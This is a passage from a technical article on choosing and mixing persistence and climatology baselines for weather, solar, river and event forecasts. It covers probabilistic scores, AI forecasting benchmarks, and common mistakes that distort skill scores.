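Adding the whole correction made the forecast worse, but adding a quarter of it gave a better forecast than adding all or none. Any share between 0.22 and 0.42 kept c within 0.005 of its maximum. The best share by squared error was 0.27.

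They chose the share on the same forecasts they used for scoring, which makes the result look better than it should. The flatness limits how much the choice can have helped, but does not show that the correction is useful. When they resampled the record in one-year blocks, the 95% interval for the gain of 0.054 over the regression alone was 0.003 to 0.104. With blocks of two, three or four years, the interval included zero.

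The best share also depends on lead time. The correction was dropped at lead times beyond eighteen months because it no longer had a clear relationship with the regression's errors. Keeping a share of 0.25 would have lowered c by 0.113 at 24 months.

### Shrinking the weight

A forecaster with little data need not choose between a fitted weight and a fixed one. Shrinking moves the fitted weight part of the way towards a fixed value w₀, such as one half:

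$$w = w_0 + k\,(\hat w - w_0), \qquad k = \frac{n}{n + n_0}, \qquad n_0 = \frac{1-r^2}{(r-w_0)^2}$$

This value of k minimises the expected error, and n₀ is the number of pairs at which the fitted weight starts to beat the fixed one. At r = 0.6, with w₀ set to one half, n₀ is 64. With 64 pairs, the best weight is therefore halfway between the fitted weight and one half, and it has half the excess error of either. With 640 pairs, k is 0.91 and shrinking makes little difference. Since r is unknown, the forecaster has to estimate or guess k too, so the real gain is smaller.

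In their review, Wang and colleagues describe several methods of this kind for larger sets of forecasts. In 1990, for instance, Diebold and Pauly pulled regression weights towards equal weights. Forbidding negative weights is a cruder form of shrinking. Wang and colleagues cite work by Gunter and Aksu in which this restriction did at least as well as a plain average and better than the other regression methods.

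For persistence and climatology, the weight implied by a constant rate of decay is usually a better target than one half at long leads, because it falls towards zero as the anomalies fade.

### When conditions change

If r changes by d, perhaps because the climate has shifted or a river has been dammed, keeping the old weight adds d²σ² to the mean squared error. Refitting on only the m pairs since the change adds about (1 − r²)σ²/m, where r is the new value. Refitting on new data alone therefore gives a lower error once m exceeds (1 − r²)/d². That takes about 19 independent pairs if r falls from 0.7 to 0.5, and about 230 if it falls from 0.7 to 0.65.

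Forecasters rarely know when a change happened, so they often refit on a moving window of recent data or give older data less weight. Wang and colleagues warn that this makes the weights noisier and works poorly when nothing has changed.

*Corrected Forecast Combinations* (Liu and Vasnev, 2026) tests how quickly an estimated weight adapts. Its method adds a fraction of a combined forecast's last error to the next forecast. This is damped persistence applied to forecast errors, whose long-term average is taken to be zero. The paper compares a fixed fraction of 0.5 with one re-estimated at every step from all past errors. It uses 5,000 simulations of 120 periods each, in which the autocorrelation of the errors changes halfway through, with no direct signal of the change to either method.

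When the autocorrelation fell from about 0.73 to 0.15, both corrections made the forecasts worse. After the change, the fixed fraction raised the MSE by 11% compared with no correction, and the estimated fraction raised it by 21%. In the first twelve periods, the increases were 14% and 35%. When the autocorrelation rose instead, both corrections helped, with the fixed fraction cutting the MSE by 45% and the estimated one by 38%. The estimated fraction adjusted slowly because its average still included errors from before the change. The fixed fraction's advantage was also partly luck, since its value of 0.5 lies between the old and new autocorrelations.

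Other methods update the weights continuously from recent errors. Kim and colleagues combine an existing forecast with two corrected versions of it. After each outcome arrives, every version loses weight in proportion to its error, and the weights always add up to one. Updates come later at longer leads, because a seven-day forecast can't be scored until seven days have passed. Across 28 combinations of dataset and forecasting model, the mix ranged from 0.15% less accurate than the original forecast to 11.5% more accurate. It improved electricity demand forecasts in each of seven European zones, while one of the corrections used alone doubled the average error where the original forecast was already good.

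They found that this works only if the candidate forecasts change little while the outcomes are still pending. Persistence and climatology easily meet that condition because their rules are fixed. But the theory guarantees only that the mix will do about as well as the best single candidate in the long run. The method does not move the weight towards r, so it protects a forecaster against a bad choice but may miss some of the gain from combining.

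## Does the same reasoning hold for probability forecasts?

Many forecasts are probabilities, such as a 30% chance of rain, rather than single numbers such as 19.2 °C. The same reasoning holds for them because the usual score for a probability is also a squared error, so the best weight on persistence is still the autocorrelation r.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. Some benchmarks add up the squared differences over every possible outcome, which doubles the score of a yes-or-no question. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a test of AI forecasters, uses this version, so an even split between two outcomes scores 0.5.

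The ranked probability score (RPS) evaluates forecasts for ordered categories, such as the equal fifths of past weather used in the AI Weather Quest. It adds up the Brier scores for the chance of falling below each boundary between categories. A forecast that gives each fifth a 20% chance scores 0.8 on average.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does this for every possible value instead of a few boundaries:

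$$CRPS = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[F(x) - \mathbb{1}(x \ge y)\right]^2 dx$$

Here F(x) is the forecast probability of a value no higher than x, y is the observed value, and the second term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. The score has the same units as the quantity being forecast, and for a single-value forecast it equals the absolute error. All three scores convert to skill scores the same way MSE does.

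Forecasters also get their best expected result on these scores by reporting the probabilities they believe. If the true chance of an event is p and the forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)², which is lowest when q equals p.

### Rain on three days in ten

Suppose it rains on 30% of days in the imaginary town. Counting a wet day as 1 and a dry day as 0, the correlation between one day and the next is 0.4. Over 1,000 days, the counts would be:

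| Today | Number of days | Followed by rain | Followed by a dry day | Chance of rain next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 300 | 174 | 126 | 58% |
| Dry | 700 | 126 | 574 | 18% |

Climatology forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. It scores 0.49 on wet days and 0.09 on dry ones, for an average of 0.21. Persistence forecasts 100% after a wet day and 0% after a dry one. It is wrong on 252 days in 1,000 and scores 1 on each of them, so its average is 0.252.

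The mix gives persistence a weight of 0.4. The forecast chance of rain is 0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 30% = 58% after a rainy day and 0.6 × 30% = 18% after a dry day. Its Brier score is 0.176, which is 16% lower than climatology's and 30% lower than persistence's. The earlier formulas give the same three scores if σ² is 0.21, the variance of a quantity that is 1 on 30% of days and 0 on the rest.

The mix's two probabilities exactly match those in the last column of the table. This match required a bell curve for temperature, but it is automatic for rain because today can only be wet or dry, and a straight line can always pass through two points. If tomorrow's chance of rain depends only on today's state (a two-state chain), no forecast made from past rain records can do better. If storms tend to last a set number of days, a forecast that also uses yesterday's weather could do better.

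Persistence does far worse under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that this score is more sensitive to extreme errors than the Brier score. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so if persistence forecasts a 0% chance of rain and it rains even once, its penalty is infinite, however good its other forecasts are.

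*Forecast-Dojo* avoids infinite penalties by raising any probability below 0.001 to 0.001. With that floor, the average penalty in the rain example is 1.74 for persistence, 0.61 for climatology and 0.53 for the mix. With a floor of 0.01, persistence's penalty would fall to 1.17, so its score depends heavily on the arbitrary choice of floor.

### Adding a range to persistence

For a quantity such as temperature, a probabilistic climatology forecast treats each past value as an equally likely outcome. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017), in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*, built such a forecast for northern tropical Africa from thirty years of observations made within two days of each calendar date. They compared it with nine ensemble systems, which run a weather model many times from slightly different starting states. In the monsoon seasons of 2007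 to 2014, every system did worse than climatology before statistical correction and typically no better after correction.

Persistence needs a range too. Forecasters can give it one by adding its past errors to the latest value, and they can do the same for the mix. If the town's temperatures follow a bell curve, the average CRPS in °C is:

| Lead time | Climatological distribution | Persistence, single value | Persistence with a range | Mix with a range |
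|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.26 | 2.47 | 1.75 | 1.61 |
| 3 days | 2.26 | 3.64 | 2.57 | 2.11 |
| 7 days | 2.26 | 4.28 | 3.03 | 2.25 |

Persistence issued with a range beats climatology when r is above 0.5, as before. If it is issued as a single value, it wins only when r is above 0.75, and it loses even one day ahead. Adding the range cuts persistence's CRPS by 29% without using any new information about the weather.

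A skill score can therefore credit a model merely for stating a range. *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* (2026), a study of solar power forecasts, divides its model's CRPS by the mean absolute error of "smart persistence". This baseline holds constant the clear-sky index, which is the measured sunlight divided by what a cloudless sky would give. Because the baseline forecasts a single value, part of any model's skill against it comes from stating a range. In the town, persistence with a range would have a skill of 0.29 by this measure.

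A distribution is also more useful than a single value for forecasting extremes. After a day at 21 °C, the mix's distribution includes the one-in-four chance of an even warmer day, which its single value leaves out.

### Persistence ensembles in solar forecasting

Solar forecasters often use a persistence ensemble, which treats several recent values as equally likely outcomes. For forecasts within the hour, the version in *Short-Term Solar Irradiance Forecasting Using Calibrated Probabilistic Models* (2020) uses values of a similar cloudiness index from the past two hours.

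The choice of how many recent values to include is arbitrary, and it changes the score. Yang (2019), in *A universal benchmarking method for probabilistic solar irradiance forecasting*, argued that this makes skill scores from different papers hard or impossible to interpret. Yang proposed a complete-history persistence ensemble, which uses every past value of the clear-sky index at the same time of day. Its CRPS depends only on the site and the time resolution of the data, so two researchers working on the same data should get nearly the same baseline.

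Despite its name, the complete-history version is a climatology matched to the time of day. It gives the latest value no extra weight, so it can be very easy to beat at short leads. For example, in *Adaptive Generalized Logit-Normal Distributions for Wind Power Short-Term Forecasting* (2020), persistence with a range built from its latest errors had a CRPS of 1.36%, compared with 22.04% for climatology. Measured against climatology, persistence alone would have a skill of 0.94, so a model slightly worse than persistence would still look excellent.

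Le Gal La Salle, David and Lauret (2021), in *A new climatology reference model to benchmark probabilistic solar forecasts*, also prefer a climatology. They think a forecast with zero skill should be one that makes the best possible use of past observations, so that any skill above zero comes from something else, such as satellite images. They rejected the ordinary persistence ensemble because its score depends on how many past measurements it uses. Their alternative, CSD-CLIM, groups past measurements by how strong the sunlight would have been under a clear sky, instead of by hour. In tests at 20 sites, they found it better than a climatology that ignores the time of day and season, and a viable alternative to Yang's. But their principle also covers the latest observation, and neither CSD-CLIM nor Yang's climatology gives it any special role.

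Solar researchers have not settled on one reference forecast. *FarSky* (2026) measures CRPS skill against CSD-CLIM, while *Single-stage joint diffusion of sky images and clear-sky index* uses smart persistence, so their skill scores cannot be compared directly.

### Damped persistence four weeks ahead

In theory, the mix is never worse than climatology, but *Long-Range Distillation* shows how a probabilistic version can do worse in practice. For each place and calendar month, the study fitted the share of the anomaly to keep. It then added random bell-curve errors, as large as the forecast's past errors, to produce a range.

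The table compares this baseline with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and two of the study's own models on forecasts for 2018 to 2022. The figures are percentage improvements in CRPS over a climatology of the preceding twenty years, so a negative figure means the forecast did worse than climatology.

| Forecast of weekly temperature, four weeks ahead | Land | Ocean | Tropical ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
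| Damped persistence | −9.5 | −4.3 | 2.1 |
| ECMWF ensemble, bias-corrected | −0.7 | 10.9 | 24.0 |
| Neural network trained on simulated climate | −2.9 | 6.1 | 17.8 |
| Linear model fitted to real and simulated data | 2.5 | 7.4 | 15.3 |

At an r of 0.2, the best mix would improve CRPS by only about 2%, so errors elsewhere can easily outweigh the gain. The fitted weight is unlikely to explain a 9.5% loss. One more likely cause is an outdated climate average, because the baseline was fitted to earlier years and the climate has since warmed, while the climatology it was compared with used the latest twenty years. Another is the bell-curve range, since the study's linear models scored worse at high latitudes with that range than with one drawn from past anomalies. A probabilistic baseline with a good weight can still do badly if its centre or spread is wrong.

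### Persistence++ and the AI Weather Quest

Guan, Mouatadid and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning*, had more success by adding recent observations and climatology to a weather model's forecast. Their Microsoft-led study forecasts weekly temperature, rainfall and air pressure three and four weeks ahead, as the AI Weather Quest requires. One of its two correction steps, Persistence++, fits a separate regression at each place for each boundary between the fifths:

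$$\hat F = \beta_0 + \beta_1 C + \beta_2 O_1 + \beta_3 O_2 + \beta_4 M$$

Each term concerns the chance that the week's value will fall below the boundary:

- C is the share of the past twenty years in which the value on the matching date fell below that year's boundary.
- O₁ is 1 if the latest fully observed week was below its boundary and 0 if not. It is the same kind of forecast as persistence in the rain example.
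- O₂ is the same for a week roughly one lead time earlier.
- M is the weather model's own probability.

The regression has a constant and unrestricted weights, like Granger and Ramanathan's most general version. It minimises squared error at each boundary, and the RPS is the sum of those squared errors. Each year's boundaries come from the twenty years before it. By definition, about 20% of the values from those twenty years lie in the lowest fifth, but in a warming place fewer than 20% of the new year's weeks fall below the lowest boundary. The climatology term lets the regression allow for this.

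A second step, Debias++, subtracts the model's average past error in probability for that place and time of year. The final forecast is a plain average of the two corrections.

Guan and colleagues applied the method to ECMWF's physics-based forecasts for 2016 to 2024. With ECMWF's usual correction, the forecasts had an RPS skill against climatology of 0.07 to 0.10 for temperature and 0.06 to 0.11 for pressure. The new method raised the temperature skill by 26–37% and the pressure skill by 16–32%. For rainfall, it roughly tripled the uncorrected model's skill of 0.023. Despite these large relative gains, even the best forecasts removed only a small part of climatology's error.

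Persistence++ contributed more than Debias++. Used alone, it significantly beat ECMWF's usual correction for every variable and lead except pressure in week four.

The team entered a combined system called MicroDuet in the AI Weather Quest. For each variable and lead, they used 2024 scores to choose one of two corrected models or an equal mix of both. In the September–November 2025 season, MicroDuet came first for all three variables at both leads, ahead of 34 other teams, the corrected models of six forecasting centres, and a combination of those six models. For rainfall, all six centres' models did worse than climatology, while MicroDuet had a skill of 0.06 to 0.07. Over that season and the next, it was the only entry to beat ECMWF's corrected model significantly for every variable and lead.

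Two of the paper's authors work at ECMWF, which runs the contest, but the entries were real-time forecasts, made before anyone knew the outcome.

Besides persistence and climatology, the inputs to Persistence++ include a full weather model, and MicroDuet adds Debias++ and a neural network. The success of Persistence++ therefore suggests that persistence and climatology can still improve a strong model, but it doesn't show that they would do well alone at this range. Guan and colleagues credit recent observations for the advantage of Persistence++ over Debias++ on rainfall, but they compared whole correction steps, so the separate contribution of each input is unclear.

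### Base rates and the status quo

Forecasters of political and economic events face the same choice under different names. The base rate, the share of similar past cases in which the event happened, corresponds to climatology. The status quo forecast, that the present situation will continue, corresponds to persistence.

Suppose a country is in recession in 10% of quarters, with a correlation of 0.6 between one quarter and the next. The base-rate forecast is always 10% and has a Brier score of 0.09. The status quo forecast is 100% during a recession and 0% otherwise, and scores 0.072. The mixed forecast is 64% during a recession and 4% otherwise, and scores 0.058.

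A forecaster can find the 4% without fitting a weight, by calculating how often a quarter with no recession has been followed by one with a recession. This base rate accounts for the status quo because it uses only past cases that started from the same situation. Finding enough of these cases can be difficult. A one-off event, such as the first vote on a new treaty, has no autocorrelation to estimate, so the answer depends on which past cases the forecaster considers similar.

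The base rate matters for scoring too. If only 5% of questions end in yes, always saying 5% gets a Brier score of 0.0475, which looks much better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), which tests language models on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, therefore compares the models with the base rate within each group of questions.

When people trade on a question, another status quo forecast is to copy today's market price, which applies persistence to the crowd's probability. If prices move like a random walk, the best weight on the latest price is 1, as with exchange rates, and mixing in a base rate should not improve the forecast.

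### How AI forecasters compare with copying the price

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is a public benchmark of AI forecasters. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and half from data series such as economic statistics and share prices. Entrants see the market price from ten days before the forecast is due. The Imputed Forecaster, one of the benchmark's reference entries, uses the price on the due date.

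ForecastBench reports scores on the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a perfect forecaster scores 100 and one who always says 50% scores 50. On this scale, persistence would score 49.8 on the rain example above, climatology 54.2 and the mix 58. Before converting Brier scores to the index, ForecastBench adjusts them for the difficulty of the questions, which on market questions means subtracting the squared error of the due-date price.

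Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's market questions, calculated what copying the price would score. As of 11 August 2026:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline AI models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown to entrants | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
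| Median of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

Giving the baseline models the market price improved their scores by about 16 points, but copying the price unchanged would have scored better still. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a copy of the price they were given. The price is a strong baseline partly because about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0 or 100%.

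Dominus also tested 527 entries individually. After correcting for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Cassi AI and the superforecasters were significantly better only without that correction, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. Dominus describes the 442 as losing to the price they were shown, but the test used the due-date price, which is harder to beat. The due-date price had a Brier score of 0.077, compared with 0.084 for the older price.

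The leading AI systems now match the best human forecasters on these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) that Cassi AI was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. In early results on questions built from data series, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters. The institute suggests that language models may have an advantage on those questions, which reward looking up data and establishing base rates.

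Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts come from a single round in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. Good Judgment sells forecasting services, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

A more recent contest, on the forecasting site Metaculus, avoids that problem because people and AI systems answered the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. A team of all 274 AI systems lost to the professionals by 12 points, so choosing good forecasters first helped more than combining many forecasts.

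## Which mistakes make a baseline too easy or too hard to beat?

On ForecastBench, the score for copying the market price depends on which day's price the forecaster copies. A small choice like this changes the skill of every forecast measured against the baseline. A model that only matches the correct baseline appears to have a skill of 0.09 if a mistake makes the baseline's MSE 10% too large, and −0.11 if a mistake makes it 10% too small.

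### One average for all seasons

An all-year average is too easy a baseline, because any forecast that follows the seasons will beat it. In the WeatherBench scores given earlier, the weekly climatology for near-surface temperature has a skill of 0.72 against the all-year average, although it uses no information about the current weather. For 500 hPa geopotential, three-day persistence has a skill of 0.24 against the all-year average but −0.32 against the weekly climatology.

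### Pooling places with different climates

Differences between places can create the same false credit, even when every forecast is matched to its season. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, demonstrated this by simulating 40,000 days on an imaginary planet with two small islands where nobody can predict the weather. Each day's maximum temperature is a random draw from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of +α on one island and −α on the other. Each day's forecast is an ensemble of 100 random draws from the same island's curve, unrelated to that day's actual temperature. The event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero.

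Suppose α is 1. The temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the ensembles give roughly those probabilities. Their Brier score is about 0.135 on each island. The usual calculation pools the days from both islands. The temperature is above zero on half of them, so the climatology forecast is 50%, which has a Brier score of 0.25. The calculated skill is therefore 1 − 0.135/0.25 = 0.46. The true skill is zero, because forecasting each island's own frequency every day would score just as well.

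The false skill grows with the difference between the islands. The table gives the scores that this set-up implies. The equitable threat score, a common measure for yes-or-no rain forecasts, is the number of hits divided by the total of hits, misses and false alarms, after subtracting from both the hits expected by chance.

| Island means | Chance of the event on each island | Brier skill score | Equitable threat score |
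|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 50%, 50% | −0.01 | 0 |
| +0.5 and −0.5 | 69%, 31% | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| +1 and −1 | 84%, 16% | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| +2 and −2 | 98%, 2% | 0.91 | 0.84 |

(The −0.01 comes from estimating a probability from only 100 draws.) Pooling also makes models harder to tell apart, because a mediocre forecast and a good one both score close to 1 when the islands differ greatly.

Hamill and Juras found a similar effect in real forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day over the United States, for January and February from 1979 to 2003. The equitable threat score was about 0.415 when they pooled all locations, but about 0.28 when they scored six groups of locations with similar rain frequencies separately and then averaged the scores. They expect the same problem when a score pools seasons or times of day with different climates.

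Their first remedy is to give each place or season its own reference. If group k has n_k of the n cases and an event frequency of p_k, the reference Brier score becomes

$$BS_{clim} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,p_k(1-p_k)$$

For the islands this is 0.133 instead of 0.25, which brings the skill back to about zero. Another remedy is to redefine the event so that it is equally common everywhere, such as a temperature above the local median. That may no longer answer the original question, since a farmer worried about frost cares about zero degrees, not the median. They also advise checking any score by running a climatology forecast through the whole calculation and confirming that its skill is zero.

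Even with local references, one location can dominate a pooled score. In a second experiment, the event was a temperature above 2. The forecasts for one island were worthless, and those for the other had a correlation of 0.9 with the outcome. When both islands had a standard deviation of 1, the pooled threat score was 0.19, about halfway between the islands' own scores of 0 and 0.42. When the second island's standard deviation was 3, its own score was 0.53 and the pooled score was 0.50, because that island supplied more than 98% of the hits.

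Averaging the islands' skill scores would weight them equally, but an island with a tiny reference error can dominate the average, like the calm month in the earlier example. Hamill and Juras acknowledge that such averages may be sensitive to outliers. Comparing the total forecast error with the total error of the local references, and publishing each region's skill beside the overall score, avoids the false credit and keeps the weights visible.

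### A normal that is out of date

When the town's normal is 2 °C too low, as in the earlier example, a model that only forecasts the correct normal has a skill of 0.20 against climatology.

A shorter, more recent record reduces this error but makes the average noisier. Court (1968), in *Climatic Normals as Predictors*, tested the choice on monthly and annual temperature and precipitation at seven US stations, each with at least 85 years of data. Court used the average of the preceding k years to predict the next year, for every k from 1 to 50. In a climate that does not change, the expected squared error is

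$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)s^2$$

where s is the standard deviation from year to year. That is 1.10s² for ten years and 1.03s² for thirty, so a long record gains little. Court accordingly found that almost any length from 10 to 40 years did about equally well. The median of the preceding 15 years or so may have been slightly better than the mean.

Steady warming changes the comparison. The average of the preceding k years describes the climate (k + 1)/2 years before the target year, so if temperature rises by b a year, the expected squared error gains an extra term:

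$$MSE = s^2\left(1+\frac{1}{k}\right) + b^2\left(\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

A trend-adjusted normal avoids the lag by fitting a straight line through the record and extending it to the target year. Noise in the estimated slope adds error. With 30 years of data, the squared error is 1.14s² for any steady rate of warming.

The table applies these formulas to the town's average summer temperature in 2026, assuming a year-to-year standard deviation of 1 °C. The figures are MSEs in °C².

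| Normal | No warming | 0.2 °C per decade | 0.4 °C per decade | 0.6 °C per decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–2020 average | 1.03 | 1.20 | 1.71 | 2.55 |
| Latest 30 years | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.42 | 1.90 |
| Latest 20 years | 1.05 | 1.09 | 1.23 | 1.45 |
| Latest 10 years | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| Line through latest 30 years | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |

With warming of 0.4 °C per decade, the ten-year average has a skill of 0.33 against the 1991–2020 normal, even though both are climatologies. The ten-year average and the fitted line perform almost equally well at that rate, but the line is better if warming is faster and worse if it is slower.

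The choice matters much less for daily temperatures. The town's temperatures vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 4 °C, so with a trend of 0.4 °C per decade, the lag of the 1991–2020 normal raises climatology's MSE by only about 4%. A thirty-year normal can therefore be an adequate baseline for next week's weather but a poor one for next summer's average. This is consistent with WeatherBench 2 using thirty years and the longer-range AI Weather Quest using the latest twenty.

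These figures are calculated assuming steady warming, but real warming is not perfectly steady. Court's data end before most of the recent warming, so they can't show which normal is best today. Damped persistence scored poorly in *Long-Range Distillation*, perhaps partly because it used an outdated average, which would be consistent with the table.

A trend can also inflate a correlation. With warming of 0.4 °C per decade, a forecast that only follows the trend has a correlation of about 0.33 with thirty summers of the town's temperatures, even though it doesn't predict whether any summer will be warm or cool for its decade. Mason, in *Seasonal and longer-range forecasts*, suggests measuring and reporting skill separately for the trend and for the year-to-year changes. He also suggests expressing forecasts relative to a shorter, more recent period.

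### Raw persistence across a season

Raw persistence carries the seasonal cycle forward along with the weather. If the yearly cycle swings by A either side of its mean, this adds on average

$$A^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi L}{365}\right)$$

to persistence's MSE at a lead of L days. For a swing of 10 °C, the extra error is 0.01 °C² at one day, 13 at thirty days and about 100 at three months.

Three months ahead, the town's anomalies have faded completely, so anomaly persistence has an MSE of 32 and raw persistence about 132. Climatology, with an MSE of 16, has a skill of 0.50 against anomaly persistence and 0.88 against raw persistence. Any model that gets the season right would therefore look excellent when scored against raw persistence.

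### Persistence of the wrong hour

Wind, temperature and electricity demand also have daily cycles, so a forecaster has to choose between repeating the latest reading and repeating the reading from the same hour yesterday. Casciaro, Ferrari and colleagues (2021), in *Novel strategies of Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, compared the two for wind speed at 69 weather stations in Italy. The forecasts started at midnight UTC and covered each hour of the next two days. One version repeated the midnight reading throughout. The other repeated the reading from the same hour on the last day with data, so its readings were 24 hours old for the first day and 48 hours old for the second. The researchers corrected both versions statistically, using two to five years of past observations.

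The midnight reading's mean absolute error (MAE) was 6% smaller than the same-hour reading's on the first day, but the same-hour reading was better by 3% on the second. The midnight reading is more recent on both days, but that helps less as the wind's anomalies fade, while the daily cycle remains.

Using the wrong version of persistence makes the baseline slightly too easy to beat. A model with a first-day error 20% lower than the midnight reading's would have an error about 25% lower than the same-hour reading's. Adding the latest anomaly to the normal for each hour would avoid the choice, because it uses the latest reading and keeps the daily cycle.

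The statistical correction mattered more than the choice of hour, reducing the midnight reading's error by 18% on the first day. Casciaro and colleagues also scored ECMWF's uncorrected ensemble forecast. Its average error was about 4% larger than that of corrected persistence, but would have been roughly 15% smaller than that of uncorrected persistence. For a fair comparison, either both the model and the baseline should be corrected or neither should.

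An outdated reading also weakens persistence. If the town's forecaster uses yesterday's temperature to forecast tomorrow's because today's reading is late, r drops from 0.7 to 0.49 and persistence's MSE rises from 9.6 to 16.3. A model that receives today's reading and has an MSE of 8.16 then has a skill of 0.50 against persistence instead of 0.15.

### Test years in the climatology

The remaining mistakes make the baseline too hard to beat. One is including the year being scored in the climatology, which pulls the average towards that year's value. An average of K years has an MSE of σ²(1 − 1/K) on those same years but σ²(1 + 1/K) on a new one, where σ² is the MSE of a forecast of the true normal. With ten years of data, a model with an MSE of σ² has a skill of 0.09 against a climatology scored on new years and −0.11 against one scored on the years it averages. With thirty years, the figures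 are 0.03 and −0.03.

*Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space*, the September 2026 river-flow benchmark, has this overlap because its climatology covers 1992 to 2025 and its test years are 2024 and 2025. At one set of river points, climatology had a CRPS of 4.67, and a neural network taken from Google's flood forecasting system had 4.64, a skill of only 0.006. By the formula above, removing the test years from the climatology could raise its CRPS by up to about 3% and the network's skill to as much as 0.04. The benchmark's new model had a CRPS of 3.76 and a skill of 0.19, so the overlap hardly affects the main result.

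When there is a trend, leaving only the test year out of the climatological average can make the baseline too hard to beat. With warming of 0.4 °C per decade, the average of the preceding thirty summers predicts the town's next summer with an MSE of 1.42. The average of the fifteen summers before the target and the fifteen after it has an MSE of 1.03, because the errors from the trend cancel. That forecast uses later summers, so nobody could have issued it, and it makes the baseline's error 27% too small.

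Leaving out one year at a time also distorts correlations. Omitting a warm year lowers the average of the remaining years, so climatology's forecasts are slightly lower for warm years than for cold ones. Their correlation with the outcomes is exactly −1, so almost any model looks good by comparison. Mason advises against leave-one-out tests in almost all cases because they tend to overstate a model's skill. He usually prefers to forecast later years using only earlier ones, even if that leaves just five or ten years for testing.

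### Why the sample's own average makes a score improper

Taking the reference from the test data causes another problem. The Brier score is proper, meaning that it rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson point out in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the Brier skill score is not proper when its reference is the event frequency in the test sample. The forecaster's error is then divided by a number that depends on the outcomes.

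Suppose a test lasts four days. One of the first three days was wet, and the forecaster believes there is a 50% chance of rain on the last. If it rains, two of the four days are wet, so the reference Brier score is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it stays dry, one of the four is wet, so the reference is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. The same squared error on the last day lowers the skill score by a third more if that day is dry than if it is wet. The forecaster therefore gets the best expected skill score by forecasting 43% instead of 50%.

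The incentive fades as the test gets longer. If 29 of the first 99 days in a 100-day test were wet, the best report is 49.5%. Jolliffe and Stephenson note that the skill score is proper only in the limit of a large sample. If the base rate comes from other data, the reference is a fixed number and the skill score is proper for a test of any length. The Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency has the same weakness as the sample-based Brier skill score, because it divides by the variance of the test observations.

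They also prove that a proper score that averages over separate forecasts, as is usual, can't give every constant forecast the same expected result. In the town where it rains on 30% of days, always saying 50% has a skill of −0.19 relative to always saying 30%, though neither forecast uses any information about the day. Beating a poor constant forecast is therefore weak evidence of skill, and they suggest requiring a forecasting system to beat the best unskilled forecast available.

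### Tuning the baseline on the test data

Choosing the weight on persistence, the averaging window or the range of years by looking at test scores makes the baseline look better than it would be in use. Tuning the weight on 20 independent pairs of test days gives the town's one-day mix an average MSE of about 7.75 on those pairs, compared with 8.6 when the weight is fitted on 20 earlier pairs. A model with an MSE of 8 would have a skill of −0.03 against the mix tuned on the test days and 0.07 against the mix fitted on earlier days.

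Tuning a baseline on the test data can lead to a false claim of failure but not a false claim of skill, so it is less serious than tuning the model on that data. The neural network of Nowak and colleagues lost to damped persistence tuned this way, but they fitted only one weight per lead time to a year of global maps, so the tuning probably helped the baseline little.

### Observations that the model does not receive

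Persistence needs the latest observed value. If a model doesn't receive that value, the comparison tests how useful the observation is as well as how good the model is. In the river benchmark, persistence repeats the previous day's flow. The learned models receive past weather, weather forecasts and descriptions of the land, but no past river flow, so they must infer how much water the river holds. *Distributed Hydrological Modeling in the Feature Space* acknowledges that this gives persistence an advantage.

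The results for the test years depend on the measure. The Kling–Gupta efficiency scores forecasts on their correlation with the observations and on how closely their variability and mean match those of the observations. A perfect score is 1.

| Forecast | Kling–Gupta efficiency | RMSE (m³/s) | Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 0.468 | 12.06 | −0.076 |
| Google-based network, older version | 0.269 | 10.98 | 0.151 |
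| Google-based network, newer version | 0.249 | 11.52 | 0.085 |
| The benchmark's own model | 0.474 | 9.85 | 0.314 |

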